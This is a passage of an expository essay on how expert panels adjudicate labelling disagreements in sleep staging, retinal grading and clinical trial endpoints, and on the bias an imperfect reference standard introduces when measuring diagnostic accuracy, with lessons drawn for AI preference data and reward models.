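Their experts were 36 sleep technologists, who read overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A technologist assigns each 30-second segment to one of five stages: wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and three stages of non-REM sleep. The researchers divided the technologists into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording. Three patients were healthy, and the others had Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease or sleep apnea. The recordings contained 10,349 segments in total.

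Each technologist first scored the whole night alone. The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed segments online under pseudonyms, because in pilot meetings the more dominant or experienced people had sometimes swayed the rest. The reviewer saw all three current scores and any reasons already given, chose a stage again, and had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the official scoring manual. Under one rule, for example, a segment counts as REM sleep when the eyes move rapidly, the chin muscles are slack and the brain waves are small and of mixed frequency. The reviewer also marked how far the segment met each condition and could add a comment. The process ended after three rounds, one for each technologist.

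The trained technologists applied a detailed manual to the same recordings but initially disagreed on 4,543 segments, or 44 percent. The three rounds resolved 63 percent of those disagreements and left 1,667 segments in dispute, or 16 percent of the dataset.

However, the procedure probably overstates how much disagreement was unresolvable, because each technologist reviewed a disputed segment only in their own round. If the first reviewer keeps "REM" and the other two later explain why the segment shows light sleep, the segment counts as unresolved, even though the first reviewer might have been persuaded if given another turn.

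### What predicted a lasting disagreement

Schaekermann and colleagues then examined which features of the panels and recordings were associated with lasting disagreement. The strongest predictor by far was whether the technologists differed over slow-wave activity, the large, slow brain waves of deep sleep. When only some of a panel cited it in their reasons, the odds that the segment would stay unresolved were about 170 times as high, other things being equal.

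That number is less impressive than it looks, because the predictor partly measures the disagreement it is supposed to predict. Technologists had to cite a rule that supported the stage they chose, and the rules for deep sleep mention slow waves. Someone who holds out for deep sleep will therefore cite slow waves, while a colleague who prefers a lighter stage mostly won't. The comparison between features is more useful. Disputes involving major body movements tended to end in agreement, perhaps because a movement is hard to deny once somebody has pointed it out.

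Technologists could also filter out some frequencies, which changes how the waves look on the screen. When only some members of a panel had the filter on, the odds of a lasting disagreement were about 2.3 times as high. During the pilot meetings, adjusting the display had sometimes settled a dispute without further argument, but the online system didn't let technologists apply a colleague's display settings. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest adding this feature. Panel members who disagreed on some of the 1,667 unresolved segments may have been looking at different displays of the same waves.

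Panels that combined more experienced technologists with less experienced ones also had more lasting disagreements, as did the panels that scored patients with Parkinson's disease. But there were only 12 panels, and just one scored each patient. The Parkinson's result rests on three patients and the nine people who scored them, so it could easily reflect those particular people.

Adjudication also significantly lowered the share of sleep scored as REM, a number doctors use, across the 12 recordings, with changes ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%. People with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease tend to have less REM sleep, and its return can show that treatment for sleep apnea is working. The technologists said they trusted the adjudicated records more than their own first attempts, though one wrote, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." Their trust is some evidence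 for the adjudicated scores, but without an independent measure of the patients' sleep, the study doesn't establish that the lower figures were more accurate.

### Crowdworkers with an answer key

An answer written before the discussion would remove the circularity, and an earlier experiment had such answers for some of its material. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place, and official guidelines determined the right answer for 25 of the 40 sentences. In the other, they decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers chose 40 short reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

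Workers first answered alone. The researchers then formed groups of three, each with one dissenter, and each group discussed the case in writing over two rounds. Some groups lost a member along the way. Afterwards, every worker privately chose one of the two labels or declared the case "irresolvable".

On the sentences with official answers, workers were more accurate after the discussion. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, and one of them also saw how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably, although they had only 24 and 26 members. This suggests that the gain came from hearing reasons and that simply learning about a disagreement does little. The workers' own accounts fit this explanation, since they described pointing out words that others had overlooked, questioning assumptions that the sentence didn't support, and going back to the definition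 of "lived in".

In groups that began two against one, the majority's original label prevailed after discussion only about half the time. Otherwise, the group either adopted the dissenter's label or stayed divided.

Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members described a case as subjective, its definition as fuzzy or its evidence as contradictory. But the workers gave these descriptions after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to persuade two strangers. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people can recognize an irresolvable case when they see one.

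More surprisingly, sarcasm caused more disagreement at the start, yet groups settled a slightly higher share of their disputes about it than of their disputes about sentences. The difference was not statistically significant. So a task can cause more disagreements without making them harder to settle.

The groups may sometimes have discovered whether a review was sarcastic. One worker wrote that a second reading had made the joke obvious. But workers earned a dollar for each stage and could earn another 50 cents for a case if the whole group chose the correct answer. Nobody knew the correct answer for sarcasm, so workers had a chance at the bonus only if they agreed. That gave them a reason to accept a plausible argument even if they still read the review differently.

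### Whether a second panel would agree

A consensus label is more credible if a different panel would have reached the same one. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having five panels of three retina specialists each adjudicate the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, taking turns until they agreed. Two of the remote panels also had to assess specific features of the eye. Weighted kappas between the remote panels and the in-person panel ranged from 0.921 to 0.963, and the panels that assessed specific features reached consensus in fewer rounds.

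This is strong evidence that the grades didn't depend much on who was on the panel. But the measure uses quadratic weights, so on a five-point scale a one-point difference counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. In Krause's study, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with their consensus, yet it missed 25 of the 210 photographs that showed moderate or worse disease. Two panels with a kappa of 0.95 could likewise disagree about whether some patients need a referral.

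A reading center also repeated the whole process with new readers. In Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, readers with more than ten years' experience graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. In one method, a senior reader ruled on disagreements between two others. In the second, the final grade was the majority grade of three or more readers, and in the third, a single reader assigned it. All three methods were reproducible, with weighted kappas above 0.8.

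Majority rule scored highest, but it left 11 percent of the images ungradable, compared with 1.5 percent for the other methods. It may have looked more consistent partly because it left difficult images ungraded, much as Nvidia's kappa rose when Wang and colleagues removed contested comparisons. Domalpally and colleagues recommend having a senior reader decide because this loses less data.

Agreement between panels doesn't show that their labels are correct. Retina specialists have similar training and use the same scales, so a blind spot they all share would appear in every panel's labels. For preferences, a second panel from the same annotator pool would have the same weakness. If five groups of secular annotators all chose the secular reply to the grief prompt, their kappa would be very high even if religious annotators would have chosen differently.

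### The same grade from different lesions

*Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, May 2026) examined individual lesions rather than overall grades. The researchers asked three senior retina specialists to mark every lesion in 51 photographs, most of which showed mild disease. On average, 38 percent of the lesions a specialist marked were marked by neither colleague. All three found the same microaneurysm only 10 percent of the time. One specialist marked as many lesions as the other two combined. Some of the "microaneurysms" were again dust on the lens.

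Although the three specialists disagreed about much of the evidence in the photographs, they largely agreed when they graded them by eye. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.92. It fell to 0.74 when the researchers instead calculated grades by applying the official criteria to each specialist's marks. By this method, the specialist who marked the most lesions would have overstated the disease in most of the photographs, but the same person was the least likely of the three to overstate it when grading by eye. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues conclude that experienced doctors rely on an overall impression that the written criteria don't capture. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the gap between the two kinds of agreement is large.

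Adjudication did not resolve one dispute in this study. Small hemorrhages and microaneurysms both look like red dots. When the specialists disagreed about a dot, one of them called it a hemorrhage 76 percent of the time, another 30 percent, and the third 6 percent. The researchers suspected the display settings, because the first specialist had often used contrast enhancement. But when two of the specialists reviewed the disputed dots together without the enhancement, neither changed their mind.

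The dispute over whether the lesion was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage lasted because the ordinary photograph didn't contain enough information to settle it, and it didn't involve anyone's values. The standard way to tell the two apart is fluorescein angiography, in which a doctor injects a dye and photographs it passing through the blood vessels.

Krause's panel also had to tell hemorrhages from microaneurysms. That distinction accounted for 16 percent of its discrepancies with the ophthalmologists and could decide whether an eye counted as mild or moderate. The panel also worked from ordinary photographs, and it reached a consensus every time. It may have had clearer images or better arguments, but it was also required to agree, and the two specialists in 2026 were not. For dots like these, requiring consensus may produce a label without establishing what the dot is. Since 2016, the American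 Academy of Ophthalmology has no longer separated microaneurysms from small dot hemorrhages, because graders couldn't reliably tell them apart.

Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues gave three readers the same AI-generated map of lesions for 16 of the photographs and asked them to correct it. The average overlap between the readers' marked areas was 0.71, compared with 0.16 among the specialists who had worked from scratch. About 90 percent of the final lesions came directly from the AI's map. The comparison is complicated because two of the readers were new to the study, and the researchers didn't test whether readers trusted the AI too much. Readers may have agreed more because the AI helped them mark lesions accurately or because they left its mistakes uncorrected.

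### From diagnoses to preferences

The medical studies give developers a good reason to let annotators talk when one of them may have missed something. Mistakes and fabrications caused some of the disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An annotator who has looked up a citation and found that it doesn't exist is in the same position as the specialist who spotted the red dot. Four colleagues who liked the response's confident tone would outvote her, but she could show them the failed search in a minute.

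Discussion should also help when a rule is unclear. Annotators may be applying different rules without realizing it, like the specialists who measured one and two disc diameters. Once they notice, the developer can choose a rule and have the affected comparisons judged again. In medicine, researchers could follow patients to see how many cases of swelling each rule catches and how many needless referrals it causes. A developer could require replies about grief to stay secular unless the user mentions religion, and could ask users how they liked the results. But some users would prefer the secular replies and others would miss the religious ones, so the annotators' original disagreement would remain.

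Adjudicating a grade doesn't answer medicine's own value questions. Two specialists could agree about every lesion and still disagree about how many false alarms to accept in order to miss less disease. Krause and colleagues deliberately set their network to miss very little. When its grade differed from the consensus by two steps or more, it was too high 53 times and too low 3 times. That suits a screening program with enough doctors to examine the extra patients, but a clinic with a long waiting list might want a different balance.

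*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguous items from items on which people disagree. Ambiguous items get more context, while the others go to a discussion that produces new guidelines. The researchers tried this on two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, disagreement fell by 22 percent for word pairs and 11 percent for toxicity. Two tasks are not enough to establish a pattern, but toxicity is closer to the kind of judgment that preference data contains, and most of the disagreement about it remained after discussion.

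Disagreement can survive discussion even when it isn't about values, as it did with the red dots. Two annotators could argue at length about a response on drug interactions and never agree because neither knows the pharmacology. Display can matter too, as with the filter settings, since one annotator may see a formatted table where another sees raw symbols. Before labeling a dispute as a value difference, a developer should check whether a missing fact or a different display would explain it.

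An agreement needs checking too. Suppose the two annotators who preferred the religious reply to the grief prompt switch to the secular one after a discussion. If they switched because a colleague pointed out that the user had earlier mentioned being an atheist, they learned something relevant and the new label is better. But they may have switched because they were tired of arguing or wanted the bonus. The developer could ask each of them again a week later, alone and with "irresolvable" as an option. Someone whose mind had really changed would probably still choose the secular reply and be able to say why.

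The panel's reasons are worth keeping even when its members agree. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Schaekermann, 2020) reports a small experiment in which ten general practitioners made more accurate diagnoses after reading specialists' discussions of difficult cases. A consensus grade alone would have given them the specialists' answer without showing them how to reach it.

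## How a panel's procedure can bias its verdict

Readers can check a panel's reasons if they are written down, but more often they get only the verdict and little information about how the panel reached it. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which two or more experts weighed several test results to make a final diagnosis. Researchers use such panels for conditions that no single test can settle, such as dementia and heart failure. Sixty-seven of the studies (83 percent) left out some detail that another team would need to repeat the procedure, and only 29 explained how the panel dealt with disagreements. Often it was unclear whether "consensus diagnosis" meant that the experts had talked until they agreed or only that a group had made the diagnosis.

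Bertens and colleagues counted 17 combinations of first reading, decision and tie-breaking, including some in which nobody had described one of the stages. (For their own review, two people read each paper and discussed any discrepancies. They didn't measure how often the two had agreed.)

Practice still varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved for analyzing images of the eye. Of the 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 17 percent had one grader, 26 percent had two, 25 percent had three or more, and the rest had an unknown number. Some teams settled disagreements by discussion or majority vote, some passed the images around until everyone agreed, and some asked a senior clinician. According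 to *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (2017), there is little consensus about which approach is best.

Some of this variety may be harmless. Researchers have measured the effects of a few of these choices, but have offered only plausible warnings about others.

### Who sits on the panel

Of the 63 studies in Bertens's review that gave the panel's size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Two people can't outvote each other, so a disagreement ends when one of them gives way or somebody else decides. Bertens and colleagues think three or fewer members seems low for difficult diagnoses, and suggest an odd number if the panel votes.

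As with the jury theorem, extra members help only if they make different mistakes. If three readers each independently miss a certain kind of lesion 20 percent of the time, a majority vote misses it about 10 percent of the time. If they all miss the same lesions, the vote does no better than one reader.

Choosing senior panelists may protect against error less than expected. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, cite a 2010 dementia study by Gabel and others in which panels of trainees and experts did not differ in accuracy. Gabel's team stressed choosing people who were likely to make different kinds of errors.

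Bertens and colleagues also recommend that the same members judge every patient if possible, which makes the diagnoses more consistent. This advice could do harm when applied to preferences. Suppose a single arbiter settles 1,000 disputed comparisons about grief, and 40 percent of the pool she is drawn from prefer religious replies. If she follows her own taste, nearly all 1,000 labels will favor the same kind of reply. Her labels will be consistent, but a developer who hired a different arbiter could get the opposite dataset. If randomly chosen members of the pool ruled on the comparisons instead, roughly 40 percent of the labels would favor religious replies.

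### What the panel sees

Suppose researchers want to know how well a new blood test detects heart failure. They give a panel of experts each patient's file, including the blood test result, and ask for a diagnosis. If the experts rely on the blood test, their diagnoses will match it more often, and the researchers will overestimate its accuracy. This is called incorporation bias. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, say that panel members must not know the result of the test under study. But of the 53 studies in Bertens's review that described what the panel could see, 21 let the panel see everything.

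If the result is hidden, the panel may misdiagnose patients whom the test would have helped it to classify. Bertens and colleagues suggest that the panel decide twice, first without the result and then with it, so that researchers can count how many diagnoses change. Only two of the 81 studies did this. Their review supports the warning about incorporation bias, but Bertens and colleagues didn't measure how much the bias inflates accuracy.

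An AI judge could benefit in the same way. If annotators see the judge's choice before they settle a comparison, and the developer then scores the judge against the annotators' labels, the judge will look better than it is.

Ong and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem. In some studies, a single grader labeled the images, and a reviewer then checked only those on which the AI and the grader disagreed. Suppose the AI and the grader agree on 900 of 1,000 images, and the reviewer sides with the AI on 40 of the other 100. The AI's measured accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent. If there are only two possible labels, the review can't lower it. Nobody rechecks the images on which the AI and the grader made the same mistake.

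The format of the evidence can matter too. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) describes a trial in which hospital staff and central experts both scored patients' disability after a stroke. The two groups agreed 63 percent of the time when the experts used phone recordings and 87 percent when they used video.

### Judging alone, then together

If an expert writes down an answer in private before the panel meets, any later shift toward the group's answer can be detected. In Bertens's review, panel members judged alone first in 24 studies and went straight to a meeting in 11. The other 46 studies gave no details.

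Handels and colleagues tested a procedure with a private first round. Three experts read the files of 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, including two years of follow-up. They recorded online whether each patient had dementia or a milder condition, what had caused it, and whether the patient had declined. The researchers kept these first answers unchanged. The experts then met to discuss the cases on which they differed, with a facilitator who made sure everyone could speak. Average agreement rose from 52 to 94 percent, while the experts' average confidence in their diagnoses stayed at 85 percent.

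The experts' confidence may have stayed the same because they gave way without being persuaded, or because they were as sure of their new answers as of their old ones. Some of the agreement probably came from settling definitions. Even when they could see the follow-up, the experts at first agreed on the course of the disease in only 4 of the 11 cases, and they spent part of the meeting discussing how much decline should count. The researchers also counted a mixed diagnosis of Alzheimer's and vascular disease as either one, to make consensus easier.

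None of the experts felt unable to speak, but one thought they had not contributed equally to the discussion. Handels and colleagues suspect this was because one member had little clinical experience. This evidence is one person's impression of one meeting. The organizers of the sleep-staging study hid names after seeing dominant people sway others in pilot meetings, which is also an informal observation. Neither team compared panels with visible and hidden rank or varied who spoke first, so neither could say how large these effects are. Dissenters don't always give in. In the crowdworker experiment by Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, the initial majority's label prevailed only about half the time, though those workers were strangers with no rank to defer to.

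A panel can keep its members from deferring to a louder colleague by never meeting. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the committee worked in POINT, a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Software picked two adjudicators at random for each event, and they classified it separately. If they disagreed, a third adjudicator also classified it separately, and the chair decided only if the third agreed with neither. Because the adjudicators never discussed an event, they also couldn't point out what a colleague had missed.

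The benefit of discussion seems to depend on the material. Discussion helped Krause's retina specialists find disease that their votes had missed. Handels and colleagues report that in Gabel's dementia study, a majority vote was about as accurate as forced consensus. The results may differ because a retina specialist can point to an overlooked red dot, while dementia experts more often disagree about how to weigh findings they have all seen.

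### How a deadlock ends

One heart disease study in Bertens's review counted the disease as absent whenever the four panel members couldn't agree. Such a rule reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Suppose three doctors each recognize a disease 80 percent of the time when it is present, and wrongly report it 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If they judge independently, a majority vote catches about 90 percent of cases and raises a false alarm for about 3 percent of healthy patients. If any disagreement counts as "absent", they catch only 51 percent of cases and raise almost no false alarms. Discussion would change these numbers, but the rule would still count every case that stayed in dispute as absent.

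A developer might decide to label the refusal as the better response whenever annotators can't agree about safety. Ruth, who objected to the video game about overthrowing the government, would then win every deadlock with Carl without persuading him.

Panels also need a default rule for cases with missing evidence. In the ASCEND trial, patients reported their own cardiovascular problems and bleeding, and a single adjudicator checked each report. The researchers kept reports that the adjudicator could neither confirm nor refute, according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*. The default turned out to matter in PARAGON-HF, a heart failure trial whose committee generally rejected events that lacked the required documentation.

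### Committees that re-judge clinical trials

Researchers can use drug trials to test how much adjudication changes a study's conclusions. Doctors at each hospital report strokes, heart attacks and other events. A central committee then judges the same events, usually without knowing which treatment each patient received. Researchers can calculate the treatment's effect from either set of labels.

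Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review of medical evidence, combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers calculated the odds of an event with the treatment relative to the odds without it, once from the hospitals' labels and once from the central committee's, and divided the first figure by the second. A result of 1 means that both sets of labels give the same treatment effect. The average was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

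Individual labels can change a good deal in such trials. Hata, Arima and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*, studied ADVANCE, a trial of blood pressure and blood sugar treatments in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Hospitals reported at least one main event for 2,443 patients. The committee rejected the reports for 366 of them (15 percent) and added 48 other patients. Yet lowering blood pressure reduced risk by 8 percent according to the hospitals' labels and 9 percent according to the committee's. Most confidence intervals widened slightly because the committee had rejected events. Hata and colleagues think the process probably cost more than a million dollars.

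An example shows how so many labels can change without affecting the result. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 don't, and hospitals report 160 events in the first group and 200 in the second, a ratio of 0.8. If a committee rejects 15 percent of the reports in both groups, 136 and 170 remain. The ratio is still 0.8, although 54 patients have new labels. If the committee rejects 15 percent of the reports only in the group that took the drug, the ratio falls to 0.68 and the drug looks better.

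Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations of mislabeling in stroke trials. When the errors favored one treatment, mislabeling about 2 to 6 percent of patients was enough to change the result. When the errors fell evenly across treatments, changing the result of a simulated trial of 5,000 patients required mislabeling 65 percent of the events.

The Cochrane review gives some support to this distinction. In 35 trials where the hospital doctors didn't know who had received which treatment, the average ratio was 1.00. In two trials where the doctors knew and the committee reviewed events found independently of the doctors, the ratio was 0.76, which means the doctors' labels showed more benefit than the committee's. In ten other trials where the doctors knew and the committee reviewed only events the doctors had identified, the ratio was 1.11. The three ratios differed by more than chance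 would easily explain (p = 0.03), but each confidence interval included 1, and the 0.76 came from only two trials.

### A borderline result in PARAGON-HF

PARAGON-HF compared the drug sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 people with heart failure whose hearts still pumped fairly well. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with hospitalizations for heart failure. The committee confirmed only 69 percent of the hospitalizations that hospitals had reported (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024, *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*). The table compares the estimated reduction in events in this trial and two others, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

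| Trial | Hospitals' labels | Committee's labels |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure | 8% (−1 to 15) | 9% (0 to 17) |
| ADVANCE, blood sugar | 8% (1 to 15) | 10% (2 to 18) |
| POINT | 24% (5 to 40) | 25% (5 to 41) |
| PARAGON-HF | 16% (3 to 26) | 13% (−1 to 25) |

The two estimates for PARAGON-HF are fairly close, but the committee's interval just includes zero, so the trial failed by the rule the researchers had set in advance. With the hospitals' labels, p would have been 0.01. The FDA (2020), the US drug regulator, called the two risk ratios "virtually identical" in a briefing document for its advisers. Its staff questioned the value of adjudication when the doctors reporting events are competent and don't know which treatment each patient received.

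It is hard to tell whether the committee was right to reject so many events. Wandel and colleagues report that nearly 92 percent of the rejected cases lacked adequate records of the required signs, symptoms or treatment, but missing records don't show that a patient had some other problem. Among patients whose first reported hospitalization the committee rejected, 26.5 percent later died, compared with 27.9 percent of those whose hospitalization it confirmed and 10.7 percent of those with none reported. These death rates suggest that the rejected patients were seriously ill. They are weaker evidence that heart failure had put those patients in the hospital, because people with heart failure are more likely to die after a hospital stay for any reason. Novartis, which makes the drug, sponsored all seven trials in this analysis and employs several of the researchers.

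Hospitals counted 226 more heart failure hospitalizations than the committee did among patients on the new drug and 290 more in the comparison group, according to MDedge's *FDA panel supports expanded HF role for sacubitril/valsartan*, a medical news report. If the extra events were all mistakes unrelated to the treatment, they should have been about equally common in both groups. The difference suggests that some of them were real, though a few patients with many hospital stays could also produce such a gap by chance.

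In 2021 a team led by Felker judged the trial's events again, using less strict criteria and assigning probabilities instead of a yes or no. Wandel and colleagues report that this, too, moved the result past the usual threshold for success. FDA staff had similarly suggested giving events "partial credit" according to the strength of the evidence.

Partial credit of 0.6 would express doubt about whether heart failure caused a patient's hospital stay, a question with a yes-or-no answer. Although it looks similar, the soft label of 0.6 for response A on the grief prompt is the share of annotators who prefer A, so finding a missing document would not raise it to 1.

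Researchers ran these alternative analyses after the trial had missed its target, when there was an obvious reason to prefer labels that made it look successful. Cynthia Chauhan, the consumer representative on the FDA's advisory panel, asked whether other companies would now try to reopen their failed trials. A developer would have the same problem if they compared several ways of settling disagreements and kept the one that made a new model look best.

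### The same average from different labels

Two committees can give a trial the same result while disagreeing about many individual cases. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, a second committee judged 998 possible heart failure hospitalizations from a trial of a diabetes drug. It agreed with the first committee on 82.7 percent of them (a kappa of about 0.60). It rejected 102 events the first had accepted and accepted 71 the first had rejected. The comparison between the drug and the placebo was nearly identical under both committees' decisions.

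That may be good enough for a trial, which compares two groups. The same may be true for a developer who only wants to know which of two models people prefer overall, and a leaderboard's ranking can stay the same even when many labels change. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, each with its own prompt and winner, so there is no second group with the same mistakes to cancel them out.

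Trial committees also mostly judge fairly concrete events, such as strokes. But in one stroke trial that Godolphin and colleagues describe, experts rated how likely it was that the treatment had caused a patient's complication, from "definitely" to "definitely not". They agreed with the hospital doctors only 54 percent of the time. Many preference comparisons require judgments at least as subjective.

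A preference panel's errors may also favor one kind of reply. If most members are secular, they may agree on the secular reply whenever grief, funerals or prayer comes up. This resembles a trial whose errors favor one treatment, where a small percentage of wrong labels was enough to change the result.

A developer can guard against some of this bias with little effort. Annotators can vote privately before they talk, without seeing one another's job titles, the name of the model behind each response or an AI judge's choice, and they can leave a comparison unresolved. Catching a bias that the whole panel shares takes more work, because a second panel with different backgrounds would have to judge a sample again, including comparisons on which the first panel never disagreed.

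The developer should also check whether discussion mostly moves labels in one direction. Krause's specialists mostly raised their grades, which was reasonable because individual readers often miss small lesions. If a panel mostly moved labels to the secular reply, it would need a similar reason, such as details in the prompts that annotators had overlooked. Without one, it is more likely that the religious annotators gave in.

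## What happens when the reference label is wrong or uncertain

A wrong label does more damage when people use it to score something else. Researchers may judge a new blood test by how often it matches a panel's diagnoses, and a developer may judge a model by how often it picks the response that annotators settled on. Every mismatch counts against the test or the model, even when the label is wrong.

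### A perfect test that seems to miss patients

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It identifies 180 of the ill patients and misses 20. It clears 760 of the 800 healthy patients and wrongly labels the other 40 ill. Now suppose researchers try a new test that is perfect.

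| | Reference label "ill" | Reference label "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 180 | 20 |
| New test negative | 40 | 760 |

The researchers don't know who is ill, so they treat the reference labels as correct. The new test is positive for 180 of the 220 patients labelled "ill", an apparent sensitivity of 81.8 percent. It is negative for 760 of the other 780, an apparent specificity of 97.4 percent. The researchers would conclude that the test misses almost one in five ill patients, although the 40 patients labelled "ill" who tested negative are all healthy.

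Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the general formula. Write p for the share of patients who are ill, Se and Sp for the new test's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R for the reference's. If the test and the reference make their mistakes independently, then

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)]

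The top line is the share of patients that both the test and the reference classify as ill, rightly or wrongly. The bottom line is the share that the reference classifies as ill. Subtracting this from the true sensitivity gives the amount that the test loses:

loss = (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)(Se + Sp − 1) / [p × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)]

The loss in apparent sensitivity comes from the reference's false alarms. Without them there is no loss, however many ill patients the reference misses. Missed patients lower the apparent specificity instead. False alarms matter most when a disease is rare. With the same reference, a perfect test would appear to catch 95 percent of cases if half the patients were ill, but only 49 percent if one in twenty were. Better tests also lose more sensitivity. In the original example, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent would lose 11 points, while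 the perfect test would lose 18.

Even a small error rate in the reference labels can make a test look noticeably worse. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 ill and 100 healthy patients and made 5 percent of the reference labels wrong at random. The test's apparent sensitivity fell from 97.0 to 92.9 percent and its specificity from 85.0 to 79.4 percent. With errors like these, a regulator who demanded 99 percent sensitivity could reject a perfect test. Some of the team worked for Immunexpress, a diagnostics company that stands to gain from this argument, but readers can check the arithmetic.

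Researchers who know how accurate the reference is can run the formula backwards to correct a test's measured accuracy. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, did this for brain-wave recordings from emergency patients in Brooklyn. They compared experts who had no patient information with experts who did, and also corrected for disagreement between readers. The first group's specificity was 64 percent if the reference readings were perfect, but 81 percent if those readings caught 90 percent of abnormal recordings and cleared 98 percent of normal ones. The corrected figure therefore depends on the estimate of the reference's accuracy.

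### Mistakes that the test and the reference share

So far the test and the reference have made their mistakes independently. If a test is exactly as accurate as the reference, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, each makes 60 mistakes on the 1,000 patients. The test's score depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes.

| Mistakes shared with the reference | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement with the reference |
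|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 of 60, by chance | 74.5% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| Half of each kind | 86.4% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect test also agreed with the reference on 94.0 percent of patients. A test with 60 mistakes can therefore tie with a perfect one if it shares half of its mistakes with the reference.

Subtil and colleagues point out that two tests may share mistakes because they rely on similar biology, or because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Shared mistakes matter most when researchers compare two tests. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually distorted the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only a little, but the distortion was strong when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

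### Panels that must decide when the evidence leaves doubt

A panel can also introduce errors simply because it must answer yes or no. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019), in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*, worked out how large these errors are for an ideal panel. Their panel sees the results of several imperfect tests, calculates the correct probability that the patient is ill, and answers "ill" if it is at least 50 percent.

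Jenniskens's thesis, *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, which includes the study, gives an example of how this goes wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 400 are ill, and the panel sees the results of two tests. For 120 patients, the less accurate test is negative and the more accurate one is positive, which makes illness 60 percent likely. The panel labels all 120 ill, which is the best guess for each patient, but 48 are healthy. The panel mislabels 100 patients in total. When a new test is judged against these labels, its sensitivity appears to be 71.4 percent and its specificity 75.9 percent, although both are actually 80 percent.

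In the study's main scenario, the panel has four tests, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 70 percent, and 20 percent of the patients are ill. The new test's true sensitivity and specificity are again both 80 percent. The table shows how the measured values differ from these in the main scenario and, using the same formulas, when one feature of the scenario changes.

| What the panel has to work with | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
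|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 60% | 75% |
| Two tests instead of four | 55% | 73% |
| Eight tests | 67% | 77% |
| Tests that are 60% accurate | 54% | 69% |
| Tests that are 80% accurate | 73% | 77% |
| 10% of patients ill | 66% | 75% |
| 40% of patients ill | 70% | 68% |

The bias is worst when the panel's evidence is weak. It also seems erratic as the disease becomes more or less common, because the panel gives everyone with the same results the same label, and that label can flip. When 20 percent of patients are ill, someone with three positive results out of four has a 58 percent chance of being ill, so the panel labels everyone in that group ill and is wrong about 42 percent of them. When 10 percent are ill, the same results mean a 38 percent chance, so the panel labels the whole group "not ill".

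In these scenarios, any reasonably good test looked worse than it was. But Jenniskens and colleagues assumed independent errors throughout, and they warn that shared errors could make a test look better than it is. They also assumed that the panel never misjudges a probability, though real panels do.

Jenniskens and colleagues advise against leaving out patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, because evaluating the new test only on the easy cases would make it look too good. A benchmark that keeps only the comparisons on which annotators agree has the same weakness if developers treat its score as a measure of the model's general performance.

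### Ten experts with the same evidence

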